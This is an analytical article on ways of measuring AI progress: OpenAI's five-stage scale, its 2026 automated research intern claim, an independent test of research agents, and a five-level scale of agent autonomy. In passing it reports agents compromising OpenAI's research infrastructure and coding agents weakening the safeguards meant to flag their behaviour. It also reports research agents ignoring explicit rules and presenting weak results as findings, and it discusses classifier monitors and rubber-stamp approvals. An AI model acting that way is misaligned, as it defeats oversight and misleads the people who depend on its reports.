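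Invention can also come before long-running action, contrary to the order of the stages, if stage 4 means helping with an invention. At a hackathon for o1 in 2024, a startup that makes engineering design software used the model to improve an airfoil, the cross-section of a wing, over repeated attempts. The first design would not fly, but the last had competitive lift. Tan said that this sounded like stage 4. Altman replied that he had expected the step from agents to innovators to be much harder than the previous one and to need new ideas, but that this demonstration and a few others had convinced him that people could get "a huge amount of innovation" from existing models. A minute or so later, he defined an innovator as something like a scientist who studies a phenomenon over a long period, and a hackathon project is too short to meet that definition.

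Stage 5 doesn't obviously depend on stage 4 either. A payroll bureau does the same calculations for its clients every month, and software could do all of its work without inventing anything.

### Which stages OpenAI has claimed

In July 2024, OpenAI's leaders told employees that the company was at stage 1 and close to stage 2. They also demonstrated a research project using GPT-4 that they thought showed human-like reasoning. OpenAI released the first o1 models that September. At its developer conference in early October, Altman said that with o1 the company had "clearly got to level two". The video commentary *OpenAI: 'We Just Reached Human-level Reasoning'* (2024) includes a clip of the remark. He repeated the claim to Y Combinator in November.

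OpenAI had published no test for stage 2, so outsiders chose their own. The video's narrator argued that it had become easier to write a reasoning problem that o1 solves and an educated adult fails than the reverse. On SciCode, a set of programming problems taken from scientific research, o1-preview scored 7.7 percent, but he thought SciCode was a better test of stage 4 than of stage 2. Someone who considered it a fair test of doctorate-level problem solving would conclude that o1 had not reached stage 2. OpenAI's wording does not settle which view is right.

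Claims about stage 3 are less definite. In January 2025, Altman predicted that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year, according to Fortune (2025). On March 5, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, discussed the stages at a Goldman Sachs conference in London. Wenxuecity's Chinese-language report, *OpenAI首席财务官Sarah Friar探讨了通往AGI* (2025), begins by stating that OpenAI had reached the agent stage. Goldman Sachs's own account was more cautious, describing agents as a third phase "coming into view this year". Friar said some agents already existed, including ones that did research, booked flights or built software.

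By late 2026, OpenAI had clearly reached stage 3 under its own definition. Its product announcement *Introducing dots* (September 29, 2026) describes "always-on agents" that can work on their own, with controls for users to review and approve actions. Whether agents can work for several days depends on how much help they are allowed. Fortune (2026) reported OpenAI's finding that more than half of the successful tasks that took its research agents four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention. Under Altman's description, an agent may ask for help, so these interventions do not necessarily disqualify it. The Bun conversion suggests that agents can keep a job going for days when an engineer supervises.

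OpenAI does not seem to have announced reaching stage 4. In March 2025, Friar said academics were telling the company that its models produced novel results, but nobody had yet tested whether these were correct. That August, Chen said models were not yet building theories, though they were helping to solve problems in mathematics and science. In November, OpenAI predicted "very small discoveries" for 2026 and more significant ones for 2028 and beyond. That forecast was too cautious, because the Navier–Stokes proof of 2026 was more than a very small discovery.

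By OpenAI's original wording, stage 4 has clearly arrived. In a January paper, OpenAI (2026) counted about 1.3 million people a week using ChatGPT for advanced science and mathematics, and reported that researchers used AI to analyze data and plan experiments. Much of this use aids invention in the ordinary sense. It is less clear whether any system pursues open questions by itself for long periods, as Altman's innovator would.

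Stage 5 remains mostly a plan. Chen called it an active area of exploration and thought it more tractable than scaling up one large model. In *The future of the firm*, an October 2026 essay on OpenAI's website, Asirvatham and Mokski discuss how AI might enter a company's org chart "beneath, beside, and between us". They work at OpenAI but write that the views are their own. The companies they imagine still employ people, whereas at stage 5 AI could do all the work.

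### What OpenAI has published since

OpenAI does not appear to have released the fuller account it promised in July 2024. Wired reported in 2025 that the company had an unpublished paper on five levels of general AI capabilities. According to TMCnet's *OpenAI–Microsoft Rift Centers on AGI Trigger Clause*, the paper challenged the idea that a system either is or is not AGI, and it caused friction with Microsoft, whose access to OpenAI's models depended on when OpenAI declared AGI. While the paper stays private, outsiders cannot use any thresholds or tests it might contain to check a claim about a stage.

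In later public statements, the company measures progress in other ways. The November 2025 post describes how AI went from doing software tasks that take a person a few seconds to doing ones that take more than an hour, and predicts that it will "soon" do tasks that take days or weeks. It doesn't mention the five stages. Seven months later, Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, announced that OpenAI was entering its "third phase". The phases describe the company's history and are unrelated to the five stages. OpenAI first did research, then became a product company, and now wants to make advanced AI abundant and affordable. One of the goals in the post is an automated AI researcher, which sounds a lot like an innovator, but the post does not connect it to the scale.

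Task length has a practical advantage over the stages because it can be measured. Two people who disagree about whether a system is an agent or an innovator can still time a skilled person on the same job. But task length covers less than the stages do, since a long task may be entirely routine.

### The stages and OpenAI's definition of AGI

AGI does not appear on the list. Journalist Sharon Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, asked whether OpenAI would declare AGI at stage 4, stage 5 or a later stage not yet announced. The Decoder equated stage 5 with AGI as OpenAI's charter defines it.

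Stage 5 differs from AGI as OpenAI's charter defines it, which requires outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. An AI that ran a small translation agency would do the work of an organization but fall far short of the charter's definition. A system might also outperform individual people at most jobs without being able to coordinate a company. Because much valuable work is routine, it might not even need to be able to invent things, as stage 4 requires. AGI in the charter's sense could therefore arrive before stage 5, or even before stage 4.

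OpenAI's executives have not treated AGI as the last level either. In her March 2025 talk, Friar defined it as the point at which AI can take on most of the valuable work people do, and said "we're getting close", even though she also said that agents were only then arriving and innovation was still to come. Her definition is looser than the charter's because it doesn't require AI to do the work better than people. Altman told the developer conference that OpenAI was trying to stop talking about AGI because the word had become "so overloaded", and that the levels were a way around it. The levels avoid the argument over the word, but they can't be used to determine whether AGI has arrived, which Microsoft's lawyers needed to know.

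### The case for and against the scale

The scale's best feature is that it is easy to understand and remember. Almost anyone can tell a program that answers questions from one that books a flight, while telling Competent AGI from Expert AGI requires a large set of tests and a sample of skilled adults. Employees and investors can also learn from the names what OpenAI intends to build next. The list has been a fairly good forecast so far. OpenAI released its reasoning models in 2024, agents became widely available in 2025, and major mathematical results followed in 2026. OpenAI deserves only partial credit for foresight, because it could also decide to build systems in the order it had listed them.

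The scale is a poor measure of progress because it has no thresholds, tasks or tests, and OpenAI judges its own progress. Goldman wrote that the public had no way of knowing how close the company was to AGI, and suggested that this might be deliberate. Claiming to be on the verge of stage 2 in July 2024 made OpenAI look neither behind its rivals nor alarmingly far ahead. The narrator of the 2024 video commentary suspected that the Microsoft agreement gave OpenAI a reason to define AGI as something very distant. Both commentators were guessing at motives without evidence from inside the company. Whatever the motive, the scale's vagueness would make it as easy to claim a stage too early as too late.

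A stage number also reveals little about supervision, since an agent is at stage 3 whether or not a person must approve its actions.

Toubia objected to the list's direction as well as its vagueness. He thought it looked more like a plan to make human workers obsolete than a roadmap to AGI, since every stage except reasoning was more about business uses than science. He is right that the later stages describe jobs AI could do, but that alone doesn't show that OpenAI wants to replace everyone who does them. Altman and Pachocki wrote in June 2026 that "entirely automating everything is not the future we want". They want people to keep deciding what is worth doing, but the description of stage 5 gives people no role.

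## Public claims that a level has been reached: OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025, OpenAI announced two goals: an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. On September 6, 2026, it announced that it had reached the first. The announcement does not place the intern on OpenAI's five-stage scale, but the claim is easier to examine than the company's claim to have reached stage 2, because this time OpenAI published a definition, several measurements and a description of its methods.

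### The promise and the announcement

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, presented the goals in October 2025. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*, the intern was meant to speed up human research significantly, and the 2028 system to run research projects independently. In March 2026, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) described the intern's tasks as ones that would take a person a few days.

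OpenAI's announcement, *Research acceleration* (2026), defines a research intern as a system that can do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The two earlier accounts include only the condition about task length. Heaven calls the intern "autonomous", a word the September definition doesn't use. OpenAI may always have meant a system that works under human direction, since interns normally do. Still, the public seems to have known the date long before it had the full definition.

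OpenAI published a follow-up on November 18, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026) but subtitled "The jagged frontier". The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) report its main figures. The table lists them beside the earlier figures. "Unaided" means no person intervened.

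| Measure | What it measures | Earlier figure | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-workdays per human workday | Use | 3.1 (mid-August) | 5.7 |
| Daily agent use, median researcher | Use | Over $600 (mid-August) | $2,400 |
| Daily agent use, 90th-percentile researcher | Use | Over $7,000 (mid-August) | $23,000 |
| Unaided success on tasks of 2 to 4 human hours | Success | 23% (March) | 46% |
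| Unaided success on tasks of 4 to 8 human hours | Success | 13% (March) | 35% |

### How much researchers use agents

OpenAI's most quoted number is 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor. This is the total time that agents ran across the research organization, in eight-hour days, divided by the total workdays of the people there. Until June 2026, agents ran for less total time than people worked. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organization as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

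Since 3.1 workdays is about 25 hours, a single agent running day and night would nearly reach the figure. Tunguz (2026) similarly suggests in *Is the 3x AI Productivity Gain just a Computer that Never Sleeps?* that a threefold gain might only reflect a machine working 24 hours while a person works eight. In practice, researchers often ran several agents in parallel. By October, over two thirds of them had an average daily peak of four or more. OpenAI's count includes the subagents that other agents start.

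An hour of agent time does not correspond to a fixed amount of human work. An agent may write a program in ten minutes that would take an engineer all day, or it may spend all night watching a training run in which nothing goes wrong. The 3.1 figure could therefore overstate or understate what agents contribute. In *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, Kahn (2026) wrote that agents "produce more than three days of research output" for each human day, but OpenAI had reported only how long the agents ran. In *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, Jungco (2026) warned that the number may sound like extra researchers.

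The dollar figures have a similar weakness because they value agent use at API prices, the rates OpenAI charges developers to use its models in their own software, and so do not show what the computing cost OpenAI. According to Willison's (2026) description of the chart in *Research acceleration*, the median researcher's use was close to zero in February and about $150 a day in June, then climbed steeply to about $600 in late August. His best guess for the climb is that staff had gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI named a shift to more expensive models as one possible reason for the further increase in the fall, along with more activity and changes in how the models and their software behave.

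The August and October figures support this explanation. The median researcher's daily use roughly quadrupled in dollars, while running time per person rose by about 84 percent. One figure is a median and the other an average, so they are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that much of the growth came from each hour of running time costing more. Emberson measured the same dollar values for the research group Epoch AI in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, so the doubling in his title refers to the dollar value of use rather than the amount of research.

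OpenAI also reported that experiments per active experimenter reached their highest level since tracking began in January 2025. This measures research more directly than running time does, but the company's computing supply had also grown, which allows more experiments with or without agents. Changes in how researchers got technical help are more persuasive evidence. They posted fewer requests in one of the main internal support channels, and one team stopped holding office hours for troubleshooting. OpenAI knew of no other human-run channel that had taken over the questions. If agents had been giving useless answers, researchers would presumably have kept asking people.

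Demand for longer tasks has also grown outside OpenAI. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The share of individual users who had requested at least one task estimated to take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold during the first half of 2026. The increase is partly a sign of users' confidence, and it doesn't show how many of these tasks Codex completed.

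### How often agents succeed

To estimate success rates, OpenAI had an AI agent classify researchers' sessions by how long the task would take a person and whether the coding agent had completed it. The analysis left out tasks whose outcome the classifier could not establish. Estimated success rates generally rose from January to July across several task lengths, although most successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks still involved human help.

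The November figures come from an updated method and count only unaided successes. They vary widely by type of work. From August 1 to October 18, agents succeeded unaided on an estimated 79 percent of tasks involving monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25 percent of tasks involving writing code for running models and serving them to users. A TechRadar article by Udinmwen (2026) wrongly treats the other 75 percent as failures, when some of those tasks may have succeeded after a person helped.

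Differences in success rates between types of work also affect the trend. Suppose agents succeed on 80 percent of monitoring tasks and 20 percent of coding tasks. If researchers delegate equal numbers of each, the overall rate is 50 percent. If they learn to delegate three monitoring tasks for every coding task, it rises to 65 percent with no improvement in the agents. OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed what they assigned. Success on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled between March and October, and better models probably account for some of that, but the published figures cannot show how much.

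Researchers' opinions are a third kind of evidence. In a survey of 101 people for the November report, the median respondent said they would give up 40 percent of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. The question was hypothetical, so the answer is weak evidence of what they would actually do, but it does suggest that the people using the agents find them valuable. In interviews, researchers also complained of "AI slop" and criticized the agents' judgment about research.

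### Checking the definition against the data

The claim that agents can do *well-defined* tasks has the best support. OpenAI could score success only on tasks whose outcome it could establish, which favors tasks with a clear goal. It also sorted agents' output by type of work, using a taxonomy from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, which divides AI research into six categories and more than sixty tasks. Agents did more of every type of work in August than in January, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of their output. OpenAI measured that output in tokens, the fragments of text that a model produces, which probably understates planning because a decision to abandon a project can take far fewer tokens than the project's code.

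The work that people at OpenAI say they still do is better evidence about planning. According to the September report, they set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. The Rundown AI adds that the researchers interviewed in the fall credited humans with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said Codex had helped generate key insights for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. If so, some agents were already contributing more than the definition of an intern requires.

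The phrase *under human direction* makes the goal easier to reach because, as with stage 3, human interventions do not count against the claim. The unaided success rates apply a stricter standard than the definition does. The phrase also suggests that people have the agents under control, which was not always true. On July 20, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. In October it reported that two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic behavior. Agents can meet the definition by working on tasks that people give them, even if they also do things nobody wanted.

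*A few days* has the weakest support. The longest tasks for which OpenAI's text states a result take four to eight hours, or at most one working day, while three working days would be 24 hours. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, had estimated how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, could handle, measured in human working time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports three estimates: 11.3 hours when METR counted attempts with certain flagged behavior as failures, 71 hours when it left them out, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these robust. Even the first has a 95 percent confidence interval of five to 40 hours, so METR's work neither supports nor rules out a model that manages a few days.

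The definition also sets no minimum success rate. It requires only that a system "can" do such tasks, which is true in some sense of a system that finishes one three-day task in ten. If an employer said that a human intern could write a literature review, most people would assume the intern usually succeeds. By that standard, OpenAI's figures make its claim believable for clear tasks that take some hours, with a researcher nearby. For tasks that take several days, readers mostly have to trust the company.

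### A company grading its own goal

The day after the announcement, Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the result, and that nobody outside the company could check the work. The article accepted that the figures were probably accurate but pointed out that they mostly described spending and volume. It proposed judging OpenAI by whether better models arrive faster than before.

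OpenAI has a partial defense. It set the date in advance, so it could not wait for a convenient moment and call whatever it then had a milestone. It also published information that a company interested only in publicity could have left out, including its methods, unfavorable results such as the rate of human intervention, and a warning that research as a whole would probably speed up less than its measures of activity.

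The fixed date gave OpenAI less freedom to choose when to claim success, but it also gave the company a reason to claim it in September. The definition had no pass mark, which made the claim easy to make. Outsiders can criticize the published methods but can't repeat the analysis, because the sessions are private.

The Rundown AI reports that, by Anthropic's own count, Claude models led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The count relies partly on Claude's own ratings, so it has much the same problem as OpenAI's. But METR also assessed Anthropic from outside and found that the company's models were improving on clearly defined benchmark tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate. METR judged that AI assistance probably explained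 most of the acceleration. Its assessment is close to the test Gear Live asked for, but it was not a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative.

### An independent test of a harder task

In 2026, researchers outside the AI companies tested whether agents can do AI research. Their task was harder than OpenAI's definition requires, because the questions were open-ended and nobody directed the work.

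Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, they gave an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 six days, $3,000 of model use, computing for experiments and web access, and asked it for a publishable paper. The researchers who wrote the original papers gave the agent's papers scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

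The agents did all the engineering without help. They proposed research directions much like those of the human authors. But they tested them on small synthetic or hand-built datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When AI reviewers criticized the research design, the agents added caveats to the text and carried on. Both runs ended with less than half the model budget spent. A repeat of one study with GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced nearly all of these failures.

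Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders had also spent months on the same question and might have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge both problems but argue that the papers were poor enough for the verdict to stand. They released material from the study so that other experts could judge for themselves.

Kirgis and colleagues present their method as a third way to measure progress, alongside benchmarks and blind peer review. Benchmarks score an agent automatically against a fixed measure, so they leave out work such as choosing hypotheses or recognizing that an approach has failed. Blind review can cover open-ended research, but a developer can submit many AI-written papers and report only the acceptances. Acceptance also depends partly on chance. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed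 on whether to accept about a quarter of them.

The study does not refute OpenAI's claim, because an intern, as the company defines it, does not have to choose hypotheses, decide what evidence would settle a question or invent a method, and a person is there to say when an approach has failed. The results are more relevant to the March 2028 goal of an automated researcher, which would have to do most of those things itself. They suggest that the gap between the two goals was wide in mid-2026.

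The agents could handle days of research engineering alone, which supports OpenAI's claim about its research intern. But they also ignored explicit rules about the length of the paper and the time to spend on exploration, and following such rules is a basic part of working under direction. They also presented weak results as findings, so a supervisor would have to check the work itself instead of relying on an agent's summary. The agents worked alone, though, and a researcher who checked in once a day might have caught both problems.

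### What depends on a milestone claim

OpenAI's claim about the research intern triggered no reported payment, and there was no independent panel to verify it. By contrast, under the agreement that OpenAI and Microsoft announced in October 2025, a declaration of AGI by OpenAI would no longer be enough, and an independent panel of experts would have to verify it. Verification would end the arrangement under which OpenAI shared revenue with Microsoft. It could also end Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last until 2030.

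Investors and customers also hear these claims. The newsletter item *OpenAI Closes $122B Round at $852B Valuation* shows how much investors have paid for expectations about the company's future. It is unclear how much the research goals contributed to that price, but meeting a deadline could help OpenAI with investors. OpenAI repeated the 3.1 figure in *The work now within reach*, a post that links faster research to better models for its customers. The figure suits that message because OpenAI sells the kind of agents its researchers use so heavily. A job title such as "intern" is also easier to repeat than a definition with three conditions, and readers may assume the system can do everything they expect of a human intern, such as learn from one week to the next.

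The claim could matter most for policy. OpenAI treats the intern as a step toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable successors. In November 2025, OpenAI had raised the possibility that the whole field should slow down as it approached that point. Kahn reports that Pachocki, in an essay published on the day of the September announcement, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common. OpenAI also wants governments to require AI companies to track their progress toward recursive self-improvement publicly. If a law used a milestone like the intern as a trigger, it would need a list of tasks, a required success rate and an examiner from outside the company, all of which OpenAI's definition lacks.

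Even then, a company might respond to a restriction by using its computers for other work. In August, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that GPT-6 Astra had critical hacking abilities, and it confined work on the model to more secure systems. The following week, the computing allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent in the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analyzed. About 85 percent of that computing went to other models, and total computing hardly changed.

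## Five levels defined by the user's role, from operator to observer

OpenAI's definition of a research intern requires "human direction" but does not specify how much. In June 2025, Feng and colleagues proposed five levels that grade the amount of direction. Each level is named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. A "consultant" here is therefore usually a person, whereas in Google DeepMind's autonomy table it is the software. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published their proposal as an essay, which argues for a framework and reports no experiments.

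The levels measure autonomy, which Feng and colleagues define narrowly as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user (whoever made the original request). They distinguish autonomy from agency, as in their example of an unsupervised calculator agent, because developers control the two differently. Developers can reduce agency by removing a tool and autonomy by adding a confirmation step.

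### One request at five levels

The essay follows one imaginary agent through all five levels to show that the level can change while everything else stays the same. The agent can operate a computer through its screen, browse the web, run code and write documents, and it shares the computer with its user. At every level, the user asks for help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

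At L1, the user is an **operator**, who breaks the request into steps and does most of the work. The agent suggests queries when the user opens a search engine, summarizes a report when the user clicks a button, and offers code completions when the user starts to chart a dataset. It may offer help unasked, but it does nothing until the user accepts, and the user makes judgments such as which data source is more reliable. Feng and colleagues recommend this level for high-stakes expert work and for people learning a skill.

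At L2, the user is a **collaborator**. The agent drafts a plan, and the user edits it directly. The user assigns the reading to the agent and keeps the hypotheses and data analysis. They work in parallel and add their findings to a shared document. When the agent hits a paywall, it tells the user, who decides to skip the article. If the agent gets stuck in a loop or invents references, the user can take over its work at any time.

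At L3, the user is a **consultant**. The agent plans and does most of the work but asks the user for advice, such as which parts of the literature to explore further and whether its references are reliable. A user who wants to postpone the data analysis has to tell the agent, which then rewrites the plan. The user can pause the agent, comment on its document and request changes to earlier work, but cannot take over.

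At L4, the user is an **approver**. Before the work starts, the user can list the actions that need approval, such as logging in to a website. The agent displays its plan but doesn't wait for comments, and it chooses the datasets itself. It contacts the user to get a password, for example, or to confirm that the report should be a casual document in bullet points. An L3 agent might instead have asked what the user wanted from the report.

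At L5, the user is an **observer**. The agent reads, analyzes, writes and revises by itself, and when something blocks it, it keeps trying or finds a workaround. The user can read the activity log and press an emergency off switch, but cannot give the agent any input.

| Level and user role | Who plans | What the user can do during the work | When the agent asks | Examples as of June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
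| L1: Operator | User | Direct everything | Before any action the user did not request | Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT Canvas |
| L2: Collaborator | Both | Edit the agent's work or take it over | Often, as part of a continuing exchange | OpenAI's Operator |
| L3: Consultant | Agent, with the user's feedback | Pause the agent and request changes | When it wants expertise or preferences, or is stuck | Gemini Deep Research, Replit Agent |
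| L4: Approver | Agent | Approve, reject or supply what is missing | When it is stuck or about to do something consequential | Devin, Manus |
| L5: Observer | Agent | Watch, or switch the agent off | Never | Voyager, The AI Scientist |

Between L1 and L2, the user is no longer solely in charge of planning, and the agent starts working on its own tasks. Each later step removes a form of user control. Between L2 and L3, the user loses the ability to take over. Between L3 and L4, the agent stops consulting the user and asks only for permission or missing information. At L5, the only control the user still has is the off switch.

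The essay is less strict about these boundaries in places. It says there "may be" no way to take over at L3, which leaves open the possibility that there is one. It says an L4 agent contacts the user only about blockers, but doesn't say whether the user may interrupt with a correction. The levels combine how often the agent asks with how far the user can intervene. These change together in the essay's scenarios, but they don't have to in real products.

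### Agents that users can stop but not steer

Some products come close to being agents with an off switch and no other controls. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025. Users of five of them could not easily intervene or redirect the agent once a task had begun. Two of the five, Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet, were browser agents, which carry out tasks on websites.

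The researchers found no documented way to stop four agents that run autonomously, including IBM's watsonx and HubSpot's Breeze. If there is none, these agents don't fit the scale, since even L5 requires an off switch. But the researchers used public information and didn't test the agents, so the products may have undocumented controls.

Other agents rarely ask the user for anything but are easy to interrupt. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an auto-approve mode in which it can take many steps without asking permission, but the user can pause or stop it at any time. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users rely on automatic approval more than beginners do and also interrupt more often. None of the five levels describes such a user, who gets roughly as few requests as an observer but can step in like a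 collaborator.

*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) adapts the levels for public bodies and other regulated organizations, and changes L5 so that the human "monitors and can intervene". This wording suits more products, but it also means that an agent a person can correct and an agent a person can only switch off can both be rated L5.

### Is autonomy a design decision?

The essay's main claim is that an agent's autonomy need not rise with its capability. A developer can choose how much to involve the user even when the agent's abilities and environment are fixed.

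Developers can give an agent less autonomy than it could handle. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, describe how ExxonMobil rates its agents on two five-level scales, one for what a system can do and one for what the company allows it to do. One system finds gaps in drilling data, diagnoses the cause and starts repair jobs. The company judged it capable of doing this work without step-by-step supervision, but a person supervises it and approves consequential actions because a badly run repair job could corrupt data that other systems use.

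A second system helps oil field engineers, who have about 20,000 unstructured reports to review each year. It could carry out tasks under supervision, but ExxonMobil limits it to giving advice, partly because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down a well. Zheng and colleagues add that the company could also limit the first system to advice without reassessing its capabilities. ExxonMobil uses its own levels, but these are the kind of decisions Feng and colleagues have in mind.

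Raising autonomy is harder, and a weak model at L4 is a good test case. Feng and colleagues say that a less capable agent can act autonomously on simple, well-defined tasks. Zheng and colleagues treat capability as a ceiling on autonomy, so a system that can only advise cannot receive permission to act. The two positions are compatible if capability depends on the task, since a model too weak to research the economics report might still be good enough to sort invoices.

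However, an L4 agent has to recognize when it is stuck or about to do something consequential, which a weak model may do badly. The user becomes a consultant or collaborator again if the agent asks too often, and is effectively an observer if it never notices trouble. Developers can avoid relying on the model's judgment by building pauses into the surrounding software. Safin and Balta distinguish a *checkpoint*, which always stops the work at a fixed step, from *escalation*, in which the agent decides when to ask. A checkpoint works no matter how weak the model is, although the person at the checkpoint may have a lot of mistakes to correct.

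In one of Safin and Balta's examples, a public-sector organization uses an agent to sort incoming documents and email each one to the right department. The designers considered having an expert approve every email, but left that step out as the classifier, which picks the department, became more accurate. The agent now sends most items by itself (L5) and passes those with low confidence scores to an expert (L4). Autonomy is a design decision in that a developer can set it, but capability limits which settings work well. The essay's proposed test partly reflects this, since it assigns a level according to how much help the agent needs to succeed.

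Users also help decide how much autonomy an agent has. CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, a repost of Anthropic's findings, reports that Claude Code's longest stretches of uninterrupted work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. The growth was smooth across model releases, which Anthropic took as a sign that existing models could handle more autonomy than they were exercising. This supports treating autonomy as separate from capability. As users gained experience, they tended to stop reviewing each action, which was their choice rather than the developer's. For a product like Claude Code, the developer sets a range of levels and the user picks one.

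### Users who approve everything

Users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Anthropic acknowledges that most of the commands are probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't show that users are careless. A test described by Hyrax is stronger evidence of carelessness. Human testers caught only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6 percent), and the share they blocked fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

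Feng and colleagues define the level by the agent's design, so a user who clicks "approve" without reading is still an approver. A Level 3 driving feature likewise stays at Level 3 when the driver falls asleep. In practice, a user who approves without reading is closer to an observer, and others may wrongly conclude from the record of approvals that someone checked the work. The essay lists meaningless approvals as an open problem at L4.

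Hyrax also reports that Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans they see. Users may disagree with plans more often than with commands, but they probably also read plans more carefully. If so, users could oversee an agent more effectively if it asked them about its plan, as an L3 agent does, than if it asked for many small permissions.

Anthropic's solution was to replace most of the prompts with a classifier that reviews Claude Code's commands in the user's place. This "auto mode" became the default for individual and team subscribers in August 2026. Hyrax reports that the classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89 percent. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

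The change gives Claude Code more autonomy on the user-role scale because the classifier now does checking that the user used to do, even though it catches far more dangerous commands than people did. A higher level therefore means that the user is less involved, but not necessarily that there is less checking. The figures come from Anthropic, which also promotes auto mode for letting its models work longer, so an independent test would be useful.

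### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body certify the highest level at which an agent can operate. Each certificate would apply to a specific combination of model, prompts, tools and environment. Other developers, and even other agents, could read it before working with the agent. The issuer might be a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, a nonprofit such as METR, or a company. The essay compares a company in this role to Cloudflare, which issues security certificates for websites.

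To apply, a developer would give the issuer private access to a working agent, along with an *autonomy case*, a structured argument modeled on the safety cases that engineers write to show that a system is safe in a given setting. In it, the developer would set out what the agent must do to qualify for a given level and no higher, with evidence that it meets those conditions. The issuer would then run its own private tests and either grant the certificate or ask for a revised agent or case.

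A change to the agent or its environment could invalidate the certificate. For instance, a new tool for editing a database would create new situations where the agent should ask for approval. Moving an agent from a document editor to a shared whiteboard could change how it divides work with its user. The developer would then have to apply again, although a minor update could get a faster review. Even the faster reviews could be a heavy burden for products that change every few weeks.

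Certificates could help developers who combine several agents. A team of only L1 agents would make no progress, because every agent would be waiting for instructions. A team of L5 agents might communicate so little that people would struggle to steer it or find its mistakes. Certificates could also help evaluators decide what to examine, such as long-term planning in L4 and L5 agents and the timing of questions in L2 and L3 agents.

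Some AI companies' safety policies treat the ability to earn money autonomously as a warning sign. Suppose an L5 agent can do this alone, while an L4 agent needs someone to approve one step. A pass-or-fail test would fail the L4 agent and make it look safer, but if its user would simply click "approve", the two agents pose similar risks. Feng and colleagues use this example to argue for tests that examine how much help an agent needs. The example also shows that an L4 certificate would not prove to a buyer that an agent is less risky.

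The strength of an autonomy case would depend on what makes the agent stop. If the surrounding software blocks every payment until a person approves it, an examiner can inspect that software. But if the model decides which payments are important enough to mention, the examiner can only test a sample of situations and hope the model behaves the same way in others. The OpenAI coding agents that weakened their own safeguards are a reason to prefer restrictions the agent cannot change.

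### Who has adopted the levels

The AI Agent Index is the largest published set of ratings on this scale. Feng is one of its authors, so it is not an independent endorsement of the scale. The index included only agents that reached at least L2 and recorded a level or range for each. The ratings below cover three kinds of product and four individual products.

| Product | Rating |
|---|---|
| Chat assistants | L1–L3 |
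| Browser agents | L4–L5 |
| Business agents | L1–L2 while a customer designs them, often L3–L5 once running |
| Claude Code | L1–L4 |
| ChatGPT Agent | L2–L4 |
| Perplexity Comet | L4–L5 |
| HubSpot Breeze | L1–L3 during design, L5 when events trigger it automatically |

The wide ranges support the claim that one system can work at several levels. They also mean that a rating for a whole product is not very informative. Claude Code covers four of the five levels, so a company that wants to know how closely its programmers supervise it has to check their settings. Even the rating of a single mode can be uncertain. Feng and colleagues put Gemini Deep Research at L3, while the index lists "deep research" as an example of a chat product's L3–L5 mode.

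The ratings are more useful for comparing autonomy with what companies disclose. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page, only four of the 13 agents with "frontier levels of autonomy" have published safety evaluations of the agent itself, rather than the underlying model.

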